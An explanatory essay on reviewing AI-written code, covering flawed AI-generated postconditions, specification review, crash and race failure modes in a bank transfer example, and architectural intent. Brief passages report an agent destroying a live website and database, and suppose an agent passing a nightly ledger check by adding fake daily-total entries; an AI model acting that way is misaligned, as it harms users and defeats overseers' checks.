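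One of the functions takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and reports whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and colleagues discuss an AI-written assertion for it. Slightly rearranged, with `ret` standing for the function's answer, it amounts to this:

```python
if ret:
    assert any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold
               for i in numbers for j in numbers)
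```

If the answer is true, the assertion requires some pair of numbers `i` and `j` to be closer than the threshold. The condition `i != j` is meant to stop it from comparing an entry with itself. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list, so the condition also excludes two separate entries with the same value.

For the list `[1.0, 1.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is true because the two entries are 0 apart. The assertion requires a pair with different values, so it fails even though the function is correct. Comparing positions instead of values would fix this.

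The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would always pass. Only 17.6% of the participants who saw this function's incorrect postcondition recognised the error.

Most of the postconditions came with a comment in English, also written by AI. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, while others were too strict, too loose or both. Even the exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, though the researchers had expected comments to help. Accuracy was lowest, at 54.3%, with comments that left out part of the postcondition. This was significantly lower than with exact comments, but not significantly lower than the 62.7% with no comment. Average confidence was nonetheless higher with the incomplete comments than with no comment, at 4.25 compared with 3.99.

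The study has several limits. The functions were short and self-contained, and a single assertion could describe most of what each one did. The assertions came from old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and possibly GPT-4. The researchers set out to study comments and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect postconditions only when they began analysing the results, so the finding needs a planned replication.

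Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to turn English statements about Java programs into assertions, it got 87 of 96 right on the first attempt. If 10 assertions in 100 were wrong and reviewers performed as they did in the experiment, they would approve about five of the wrong ones and reject about 23 of the 90 right ones.

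Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. That complicates the advice to retain the ability to reason about invariants, because many experienced developers may never have learned to judge a formally stated property and would have to learn that first.

A follow-up study, in which ten people thought aloud while judging postconditions, suggests what such a skill would involve. Participants often compared the assertion with the description part by part. This works well when a part is missing, but less well when every part is present and one differs slightly in meaning from the description. In 12 of the 50 judgments they relied at least partly on intuition, and seven of those were wrong. Some looked for an input that would break the assertion, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone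 who tried `[1.0, 1.0]` without waiting for a suspicion would find the error above.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, in which AI helps people turn what they want into specifications that a machine can check. A specification states what a program must do, separately from the code that does it. One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from the list `[1,2,3,2,4]`. A program could keep one 2 and return `[1,2,3,4]`, or drop both and return `[1,3,4]`. Both readings are reasonable, and a specification makes clear which one the user meant.

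Tests check a specification on chosen inputs, assertions check it whenever the program runs, and a proof covers every allowed input. Lahiri doesn't expect users to write formal logic. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people do better with concrete examples than with abstract statements.

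Specifications can still be wrong, either rejecting correct programs, as the assertion about close numbers does, or accepting incorrect ones. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and it required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result satisfies this even when the lists share elements. Automated checks can find such gaps, but Lahiri concedes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

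In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) tried working from specifications on a simulated banking service much like the transfer function. Farchi described the service in English with some mathematics and had ChatGPT write the program. Farchi relied on a review of the specification, a proof that transfers leave the total unchanged, and a check of the total before and after each transfer, without inspecting the code line by line. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines but the proof stayed essentially the same, so a reviewer who knew the invariant would have had far less to relearn than one who knew the code.

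However, a transfer of −50 also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi's first specification allowed a transfer whenever the source balance minus the amount was at least zero, and did not require the amount to be positive. With a balance of 100 and an amount of −50, the result is 150, so the transfer goes ahead. ChatGPT assumed in its proof that amounts were not negative, and Farchi judged the proof correct. Later versions of the specification require a positive amount.

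Farchi also removed the check for sufficient funds to see whether ChatGPT would notice. ChatGPT pointed out that balances might now become negative, then proved that the total stays the same, which was still true.

Reviewing the specification did catch some errors. One formal version allowed a transfer to take money from an account that the named user didn't own, and Farchi corrected it. Other errors remain in the published paper. Its proof takes for granted that the source and destination are different accounts, but the specification never requires this. For a transfer from an account to itself, the formula gives the account two different new balances, and neither keeps the total the same. (The Python function handles this case correctly, because it subtracts the amount and then adds it back.)

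Farchi also credits ChatGPT with capturing the rule about ownership. But the rule it wrote means that two accounts with the same owner are the same account. No user could then have two accounts, yet every user in the simulation does.

Farchi presents the work as one person's case study and says that the proofs apply to the specification, leaving the AI to make the code match it. Tools called verifiers can close that gap by proving that the code itself meets a formal specification. Such a proof is a strong guarantee, but it depends on assumptions about the language and the machine, and it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

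*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list-sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, so a verifier will accept it. The paper's tests included 182 pairs in which an English requirement and a formal specification disagreed. They were written for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepted the code in every case.

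Their tool, claimcheck, looks for such disagreements in two steps. One AI model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so the requirement can't influence its reading. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The translation described a list without its last element, which exposed the error.

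Amster and colleagues scored the tool by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of defective ones it caught. Across four formal languages, it scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than a single request that showed one model both texts. The extra step made almost no difference when the judge was the strongest model they tried, because that model already scored 91 to 95 in a single request. The specifications were short, and most of the defects were deliberate alterations, some easy to spot.

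The same average for the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment would be about 61. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result is a good reason for developers to have a model check a specification before they review it themselves.

Comparing a specification with its requirement can't settle what the requirement leaves open. Suppose the bank's requirement is, "Move the amount from the source to the destination if the source has enough money." A specification that permits a transfer of −50 matches this sentence. A tool like claimcheck could correctly find that the two agree, and a verifier could prove that the code meets the specification, but customers could still take money from one another. A capable model might flag negative amounts, but someone must still know the bank's rules well enough to decide whether to allow them, or to raise the point if the model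 doesn't.

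## Failure modes: how a system goes wrong

Once the transfer function rejects amounts of zero or less, it preserves all three of the bank's invariants, as long as every call runs to the end and nothing else touches the accounts while it runs. A working bank can't count on these conditions, because servers crash mid-job, phones resend requests, and many customers use the system at once. Reviewers therefore also have to consider failure modes, the specific ways a system can go wrong, each with its cause and effect.

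Checking an invariant means asking whether each complete run of the code keeps a statement true. A reviewer looking for failure modes asks what happens when a step stops halfway, runs twice, runs at the same time as another step, or needs something that has broken. The answers depend on the servers, networks and databases around the code as much as on the code itself.

### Fault, error and failure

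Developers use "bug", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave such words separate meanings in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in storage. A fault is the known or suspected cause of an error.

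In the transfer of −50, the fault was the missing check. It stayed dormant while customers entered ordinary amounts. The request for −50 activated it and produced an error, a stored balance of −30 for account B. A failure occurred only when the bank acted on that balance, for instance by refusing B's owner a withdrawal. If a nightly check had found and corrected the balance first, there would have been an error but no failure.

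When one component fails, its failure becomes an external fault for the next. A program that charges overdraft fees would bill the owner of account B for the balance of −30, even though the program's own code is correct. People may therefore notice a problem several steps from where it started.

### A crash, a retry and a race

Suppose account A holds 100 cents and account B holds 20, and a customer transfers 30 from A to B. A should end with 70 and B with 50. The system saves each change before the next line runs, so any changes the function made before a crash remain.

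If the server crashes after subtracting the 30 and before adding it, A holds 70 and B still holds 20. The banking app then resends the request. The function never reached the line that records the identifier, so it treats the request as new, takes another 30 from A and this time adds 30 to B. A ends with 40 and B with 50, so 30 cents are missing.

If the crash comes one line later, after the addition, both balances are already correct. But the identifier is still missing from `done`, so the retry makes the payment again, and A ends with 40 and B with 80.

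| | Crash before the addition | Crash after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A 100, B 20 | A 100, B 20 |
| After the crash | A 70, B 20 | A 70, B 50 |
| After the retry | A 40, B 50 | A 40, B 80 |
| Final total | 90 | 120 |

The bank could notice the missing 30 cents by adding up all the balances. The double payment leaves the total at 120 and no account below zero, so it breaks only the rule that each request takes effect at most once.

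Reordering the lines doesn't help, because the function makes three separate changes and a crash can follow whichever comes first. If it subtracts first, a crash and a retry destroy money. If it adds first, they create money. If it records the identifier first, the function ignores the retry and the payment never happens, though the app may report success.

The function can also go wrong without a crash. Suppose A's owner starts two transfers of 80 to B at almost the same moment, one on her phone and one on her laptop. Each has its own identifier. A holds only 100, so one of them should fail, but the two calls may run like this:

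| Phone transfer | Laptop transfer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that A has 80 | | 100 | 20 |
| | Checks that A has 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Subtracts 80 | | 20 | 20 |
| | Subtracts 80 | −60 | 20 |
| Adds 80 | | −60 | 100 |
| | Adds 80 | −60 | 180 |

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which call reaches each line first. The check for sufficient funds establishes the subtraction's precondition, in Hoare's sense, but the precondition stops being true before the laptop transfer subtracts.

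Another ordering is worse for the bank. If both calls read A's balance as 100 before either stores a new one, both store 20. B may still receive both payments, which leaves A with 20 and B with 180, so the bank has created 80 cents.

An app can cause a race by itself if it resends a request while the original call is still running. Both calls may check `done` before the identifier is there, and then both pay.

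The agent's three tests run one call at a time on a machine that doesn't crash, so they can't reveal any of this. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when people can't reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it. They say most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. For example, a fault might appear only when two transfers overlap within a few thousandths of a second, which may happen every week in a busy bank but never on a developer's laptop.

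### What one transaction repairs

A database can treat several changes as a single unit, a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. In schematic Python (the notation varies between databases), the repaired function looks like this:

```python
def transfer(src, dst, amount, request_id):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    with database.transaction(isolation="serializable"):
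        if request_id in done:
            return
        if balance[src] < amount:
            raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
        balance[src] -= amount
        balance[dst] += amount
        done.add(request_id)
```

The `with` line puts the indented lines below it into one transaction. If the server crashes before the transaction completes, the database discards the partial changes, and the retry starts from 100 and 20. If it crashes after the transaction completes but before the reply reaches the phone, the identifier is already in `done` and the retry changes nothing. Either way, the accounts end at 70 and 50.

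This all-or-nothing property doesn't prevent the race, because two transactions can both check the same old balance and then run to completion. Preventing it requires isolation, the degree to which a database keeps simultaneous transactions from affecting one another. The strictest standard level, *serializable*, guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after another in some order. The later transfer of 80 then finds only 20 cents in A.

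Several popular databases default to weaker isolation levels, and at some of these levels both transfers can still pass the check. A pull request that adds a transaction but keeps the default level may therefore fix the crashes but not the race. At the stricter level, the database may cancel one of two conflicting transactions, and the program must then run it again.

The transaction covers only changes inside the database. Suppose account B is at another bank, so the function has to send that bank a message. If it sends the message inside the transaction and then crashes, the other bank may pay B while A's balance returns to 100, and the retry sends the payment again. If it sends the message after the transaction, a crash in between leaves A 30 cents poorer with no payment made. If no reply comes, the message may have been lost, or the other bank may have paid B and its reply been lost.

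Developers often handle this by recording in the same transaction that a payment is due. A separate program keeps sending each payment, with the same identifier, until the other bank confirms it. This works only if the other bank ignores repeat payments with the same identifier. The code under review doesn't show whether it does, so the developer has to find out.

### Listing failures in advance

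Engineers have a standard method for setting out such cases, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through a system part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and trace the effects. A short version for the transfer function looks like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | How detected | How contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money vanishes | Crash between subtraction and addition, then a retry | 40 and 50 | Total of all balances falls | One transaction |
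| Payment happens twice | Crash before the identifier is recorded, then a retry | 40 and 80 | Compare money moved with requests received | Identifier recorded in the same transaction |
| Account goes below zero | Two transfers check the balance before either subtracts | −60 and 180 | Search for negative balances | Serializable isolation; a database rule against negative balances |
| Outside payment is uncertain | The other bank's reply never arrives | Payment may be missing or complete | Compare records with the other bank | Resend with the same identifier, if that bank ignores repeats |

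Filling in the table shows that the bank has no way to detect a double payment. It would have to compare the money that moved with the requests it received, but the function keeps only current balances and a list of identifiers. Someone has to add a history of movements before the failure happens.

The US military described procedures for this kind of analysis in 1949, and NASA contractors were using it by the early 1960s. NASA now has a guide to applying it to software. The analyst traces each failure from the component to the next level up and then to the whole system, looks for ways to detect and compensate for it, and proposes design changes. The guide's prompts include what happens when the same data arrive twice within a short time or several users modify a table in an unorganised way. The method is still in use, and NASA (2024) issued a handbook on a version of it for missions at its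 Goddard centre.

NASA acknowledges that the software version is slow and tedious and that its results depend on how well the analyst knows the system. It also warns that developers will insist something "can't happen" when it is only unlikely. A coding agent could remove much of the tedium by drafting the table, but the reviewer still has to notice a missing row, and someone must decide whether the bank would rather risk a late payment or a double one.

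### Working back from a symptom

FMEA works forward from a possible failure to its effects, but once a system has failed, a developer has to work backward from the symptom to the cause.

Suppose A's owner says that her balance is 40 instead of 70 and that neither account has had any other transactions. The developer looks up B's balance. If it is 50, money is missing, which points to a crash between the subtraction and the addition. If it is 80, the money moved twice, so the developer checks `done`. Two identifiers mean that the owner made two payments and forgot one, while one identifier means that the function carried out the same request twice. In that case, a server restart at the time suggests a crash; otherwise, an overlapping retry is more likely. Each observation helps rule out a cause, but only if the developer already has the possible causes in mind.

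In *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) treat troubleshooting as the core of debugging. They define troubleshooting as identifying and understanding the cause of unexpected behaviour and building a mental model of it. They based their theory on interviews with 27 professional developers, most of whom had more than ten years' experience.

Troubleshooting begins when the developer is confused by system behaviour that their mental model doesn't explain. They make small changes or run targeted tests and watch the results until the behaviour makes sense. Ruling out a cause counts as progress. *Experiential intuition*, a feel for where the problem lies based on similar past problems, helps the developer choose what to try. It draws on familiarity with the code and on general knowledge of how systems work and break.

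Intuition can also mislead. One participant often solved the wrong problem because a new problem looked like an old one, and another recommended questioning every assumption about how things work.

Starr and Storey argue that AI-written code weakens developers' intuition about what caused a bug. People who write code line by line know it well by the time it fails and often have an immediate hunch about the cause, which people who receive generated code lack. As evidence, they cite two laboratory studies of GitHub Copilot, with 24 and 20 participants. In the larger one, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, three people using Copilot failed to finish their task because debugging took too long. All 12 who tried to repair generated code found it harder than repairing their own. One "didn't have an initial intuition about where the bugs might be".

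Those studies used early versions of Copilot, whereas a current agent can do much of the debugging itself. The theory also rests on what developers remembered, since the researchers didn't watch them work. Even so, more recent accounts are similar. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and online discussions, in which practitioners reported that debugging and maintenance were harder when developers' understanding had fallen behind the code. The review doesn't estimate how common this is. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning with AI, the gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions.

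A developer debugging a colleague's code is less familiar with it than with their own, so they have to rely more on general knowledge of how systems fail. One of Starr and Storey's participants said that nobody teaches troubleshooting explicitly and that people learn it through experience with many kinds of system. If agents do most of the debugging, developers will get less of that experience. The theory implies that their intuition would then suffer, but the study did not measure this.

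General knowledge isn't always enough either. In an experiment by Böhme and colleagues, which Starr and Storey discuss, 12 professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and largely agreed on the explanations. They found four very difficult because certain settings, functions or data structures had no documentation. Starr and Storey suggest the engineers struggled to infer what the original developers had intended.

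### Which defects AI-written code contains

Knowing which defects AI-written code tends to contain could help developers choose which failure modes to study. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies, and the updated version covers work up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where code produces the wrong result or does the wrong job, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, which include reliability, performance and maintainability problems, appear in about 59%, and syntax bugs in 48%. Bugs involving memory, files, databases or hardware appear in fewer than 30%.

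The percentages are of studies, not bugs, so a study that found one syntax error counts as much as one that found hundreds. The most common stability problems concerned maintainability, such as code that was hard to read, so the stability figure doesn't mean that 59% of the studies found crashes.

The review can't show how often AI-written code mishandles crashes, retries and races. Half of the studies used public collections of programming problems, many of which require a short function that runs once on given inputs. Such tests don't include a server failing halfway through or another customer using the same account. Gao and colleagues also left out studies focused mainly on security.

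The review describes current agents poorly, even though 52 of its studies appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT models, including many old versions, appear in 85% of the studies, and Claude appears in fewer than 10%. Only three studies looked at the coding tool Cursor. The figure for syntax bugs is therefore weak evidence about the bugs a developer will find in a pull request today.

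Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, which is more useful for deciding what to retain. Respondents found syntax errors among the easiest bugs to diagnose and fix. They had trouble diagnosing bugs that came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. The transfer of −50 is an omitted edge case, and the belief that a function always runs to the end is an unconfirmed assumption.

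CodeRabbit's *Why 2025 was the year the internet kept breaking* links a rise in incidents to heavier reliance on AI, but also to faster delivery and immature processes. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in linking incidents to AI.

### A price of $1.12

Establishing that AI-written code caused a particular outage is hard. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, one lasting six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

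Sometimes an agent does damage by acting directly on a running system, and reviewing a pull request can't prevent this. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data.

The connection to a code change is clearer for a pricing error at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform. Its customers deposit tokens as security for loans, and if a deposit loses too much value, others can repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which cites Moonwell's report on the incident, traces the error to a pull request that a core contributor submitted and Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored. After the change, Moonwell's system priced the cbETH token at $1.12, when its market price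 was around $2,200.

People and automated programs rushed to exploit the difference. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell ended up with about $1.8 million in loans that no deposit covered.

Each cbETH token represents an amount of another currency, ether, and was worth roughly 1.12 ether at the time. The code had probably treated a price in ether as a price in dollars. A developer who knew what the token was could have suspected this from the wrong price alone.

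Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude for the mistake later said that even senior developers could have made it.

Moonwell had already had this kind of failure in November 2025, when a wrong price for a different asset left it with almost $3.7 million in uncovered loans. NASA's guide gives out-of-range values as a standard example of a software failure mode, and a common way to contain them is to reject any new value that differs too much from the last one. Such a rule would probably have stopped the fall from $2,200 to $1.12, even if nobody had spotted the mistake in the code.

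## Architectural intent: why the system is built as it is

The bank in the running example can't detect a double payment because it keeps balances but no history of payments. Suppose its developers add that history as a ledger, a list of every movement of money. The ledger is append-only, so programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. An account's balance is now the sum of its ledger entries. The developers also keep the stored balances, since adding up thousands of entries whenever a customer opens the app would be slow. But these are only copies, which the bank can rebuild from the ledger at any time.

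Architectural intent means the reasons a system is divided and connected as it is, and the rules that follow for later changes. In the bank's system, the main reason is that the bank must be able to show customers and auditors which payments led to a balance, so no code may change a balance without adding a matching ledger entry.

A developer can't learn this from the system's structure, meaning its parts and the connections between them. The code shows that the transfer function now writes to both the ledger and the stored balances, but not which of the two is the original. A bank that relied on its stored balances and kept a ledger only for statistics could use the same code.

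Intent also differs from requirements, which state what the system must do. Several designs would meet the requirement "Customers can see every payment from the past seven years." For example, the developers could have treated the stored balances as the authoritative record and kept a separate log for customers to read. Someone who knows the intent knows why they chose the ledger instead and what the bank would lose by giving it up.

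### A faster checkout

The bank also runs a checkout service, through which customers pay shops. It is slow at busy times, so a developer asks an agent to speed it up. The agent finds that adding ledger entries takes much of the time, and opens a pull request with this function:

```python
def pay(customer, shop, amount, request_id):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
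    with database.transaction(isolation="serializable"):
        if request_id in done:
            return
        if balance[customer] < amount:
            raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
        balance[customer] -= amount
        balance[shop] += amount
        done.add(request_id)
```

Apart from the names, this is the repaired transfer function from before the bank had a ledger. It rejects negative amounts, survives crashes and retries, and prevents the race between two payments. It also preserves all three of the bank's stated invariants. The tests pass because they compare balances before and after a payment. Checkout is also faster. A reviewer at a bank without a ledger would be right to approve this function.

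Suppose a customer deposits 100 cents, transfers 30 to a friend and then pays a shop 25 through the new checkout:

| | Her stored balance | Sum of her ledger entries |
|---|---|---|
| After the deposit | 100 | 100 |
| After the transfer | 70 | 70 |
| After the checkout payment | 45 | 70 |

If she disputes the payment, the bank has no entry to show her. If the bank ever rebuilds its balances from the ledger, she gets her 25 cents back and the shop loses them.

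The agent did break an invariant that the team forgot to state, namely that every balance equals the sum of its ledger entries. A test or a formal specification could include it, but someone has to know what the ledger is for in order to state it, and stating it may not be enough. Suppose the team adds a nightly check that the sums agree. The agent could pass it by adding one entry per account each night with the day's total, and the customer would still not find her payment of 25 cents.

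To object to the pull request, a reviewer has to know that the stored balances are copies, that the bank uses the ledger to explain individual payments, and that checkout is no exception. Even without knowing this, an attentive reviewer or agent might notice that other functions add ledger entries and ask why this one doesn't. A reviewer who knows the reason can also suggest a better way to save time, such as sending the customer's receipt after the transaction instead of during it.

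*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A developer stopped a database search from returning duplicates by calling a function named `distinct()`. The tests passed and the project accepted the change, but developers later reversed it because it didn't handle duplicates correctly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django users can choose. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one other than `distinct()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed all the tests.

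They then collected 1,787 design constraints from past code reviews and linked them to 495 issues in six projects. Agents passed the tests on up to 76% of the issues but satisfied the design constraints 33% to 50% of the time. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the design. An AI model judged the patches, and today's agents are stronger than those in the study, so the exact rates matter less than how weak this relationship is.

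### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the most important product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. They also know where its general ideas apply. Having Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, requires knowing that force equals mass times acceleration and seeing how that law applies to pendulums and planets.

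Naur observed that programs in use have to change because the world around them does. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that produce the right output, but only some fit the existing design. To find one that fits, they have to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. If so, no document can contain all the knowledge that good changes require. He concluded that a program stays healthy only while people who have its theory control the changes.

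According to Naur, a programmer who holds the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documents. She can relate each part of the program to the world, and say which parts of the world the program leaves out. At the bank, she knows that a ledger entry stands for money that has moved, so a hotel's temporary hold on a customer's money doesn't get one. She can justify each part, such as why the bank stores balances it could calculate. She can also respond to requests for change. If the bank wants to sell gift vouchers, she can judge whether a voucher is enough like money to belong in the ledger.

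Naur's main evidence comes from two groups of compiler writers. Group A had built a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. Naur writes that these patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

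His other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers solved easily.

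These cases show that capable people can miss a design despite good documentation, but not that they always will. Group A may have been better at designing compilers, and group B may have read the documents carelessly. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documents alone, but he also warns that attempts are costly and may produce a different theory, which suggests that people can still form some theory of the program. One that differs from the first team's in some details may be good enough if it lets the bank's next team make sound changes to the ledger.

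Barn and Clark, in a reply to Naur, hold that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program. Otherwise, they argue, developers can test the theory only once the program exists, which is too late. Naur's comparison with recognising faces is also weaker now, because software can recognise faces although nobody has written down the criteria. Even if Naur was right that rules can't capture a program's theory, it doesn't follow that only people can have one.

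### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) builds on Naur's idea. Storey describes a student team that was developing a product quickly until, in week eight, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, or shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. But when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

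Storey therefore adds two kinds of debt. She uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and "intent debt" for the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems can consult. The agent's checkout function is tidy, so a search for messy code wouldn't find anything wrong with it. But the team has cognitive debt if nobody at the bank remembers what the ledger is for, and intent debt if nobody wrote it down. A team can have either without the other. Developers may discuss the ledger every day and never write about it, or inherit an excellent document that none of them has read.

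Each kind of debt can increase the others. When the reasons for a design aren't written down, newcomers struggle to understand the system. People who don't understand it make poor changes, which make the code even harder to understand.

Storey thinks AI makes this worse because people tend to know code less well when they haven't written it, which is also the reason she and Starr give for weaker intuition about bugs. She doesn't expect any one person to understand a whole system, only that the team together understands enough to change it safely. Her article offers a way to sort problems, and its main example is one student team, so it can't show how common cognitive debt is. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) applies the term to one person doing one task, so that an experiment can measure cognitive debt, even for code the person has just produced.

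### What developers report

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed practitioners' accounts, selecting 76 of 135 sources for relevance and quality. These included 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies. The sources describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, and reasons for decisions that are lost when an agent session ends. In one account, a repair that would take ten minutes for someone who understood the system becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

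The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey published a widely read blog post on cognitive debt. Many accounts respond to her, so they do not independently confirm her view, although the researchers left out those that merely repeated it. People who write about their work may also differ from those who don't.

The remedies in these sources include keeping changes small enough to review, recording why the team chose an approach, and using a "comprehension gate", which lets developers merge code only if they can explain it. One source describes an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. At the bank, a question about why checkout skips the ledger could have exposed the problem, but only if whoever set the questions thought to ask it. This review includes no controlled tests of these remedies.

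For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. All 100 build AI agents for software work, and most interviewees also use such agents to write code. Some interviewees knowingly accepted code they didn't understand because it worked and they were under pressure to deliver. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

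Another interviewee described knowledge that developers pass on only by word of mouth. He has to ask a colleague why a piece of code is the way it is, but "the model has no way to ask". Of the survey respondents, 83.8% rated it effective to turn such recurring knowledge into reusable instructions for agents, and 83.5% rated it effective to have agents stop and consult a person when knowledge is missing.

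Respondents had less confidence in practices that let developers manage without understanding the code. Only 53.9% thought it was effective to hand the maintenance of poorly understood code back to AI, and 67.1% thought it was effective to keep the specifications and tests and have an agent regenerate the code when necessary. These are opinions from people who build agents, and the survey didn't measure whether any of the practices work.

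Naur preferred to let a new team write a program from scratch rather than revive an old one from its documents, so that the team would build its own theory as it worked. Regenerating code with an agent is similar, except that nobody has to build a theory. If neither the specification nor the tests mention the ledger, the new checkout service may not use it.

### Writing the reasons down

An obvious objection to Naur is that the bank could simply have written its reasons down. Many teams do this in architecture decision records, short documents that Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. According to *Lore* (2026), a record typically has a title, a context, a decision and its consequences. One for the ledger might look like this:

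```
Title:        Balances come from the ledger
Context:      Customers and auditors must be able to trace
              every balance to individual payments.
Decision:     An account's balance is the sum of its ledger entries.
Consequences: Stored balances are only copies. No code may change
              one without adding a ledger entry. Payments are slower.
```

For this change, the record serves a purpose that Naur thought only a person could serve. A reviewer who had never met the original developers could use it to reject the agent's checkout function, and an agent that read it first would probably not have written the function.

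Naur would answer that someone still has to decide which new cases the record covers. The record doesn't settle whether a gift voucher counts as money. The team can write another record about vouchers, but next year the same question may come up about loyalty points. This is a fair point about unusual cases, but a record can be very useful without covering everything. Its context helps with cases that its writers didn't foresee. Someone who knew only the decision might accept nightly totals because the sums would still agree, but someone who had read the context would know that auditors need individual payments.

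Decision records also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Lore* points out that they cover large choices, such as which database to use, but not the far more numerous small ones, such as why one function handles errors as it does. They also go out of date because people must update them separately from the code. *Lore* proposes storing reasons in the message that accompanies each saved change instead. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of architects let AI draft decision records but insisted that people judge the reasons.

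Storey reports that some practitioners see no need to record intent, because they can reconstruct what they need later. This sometimes works. Yu and colleagues used AI to extract more than 10,000 design constraints from old pull requests, where reviewers had discussed them. But reconstruction can't recover reasons that people only shared in conversation.

### Instruction files for agents

Teams increasingly write their rules for agents in files named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects checked in October 2026. AI models classified the statements in the files and labeled 74.0% of the instructions as having no stated reason. An agent may therefore be told not to write balances directly, but not why, which leaves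 it poorly prepared for a case like nightly totals.

The files are better at describing where things are than at stating rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined files from 3,346 open-source projects and estimates that about 98% of the 41,090 references to folders and files were correct. It also found 184 automatically checkable rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke at least 33 of these rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them. One file banned a library from business code that already imported it in 107 places.

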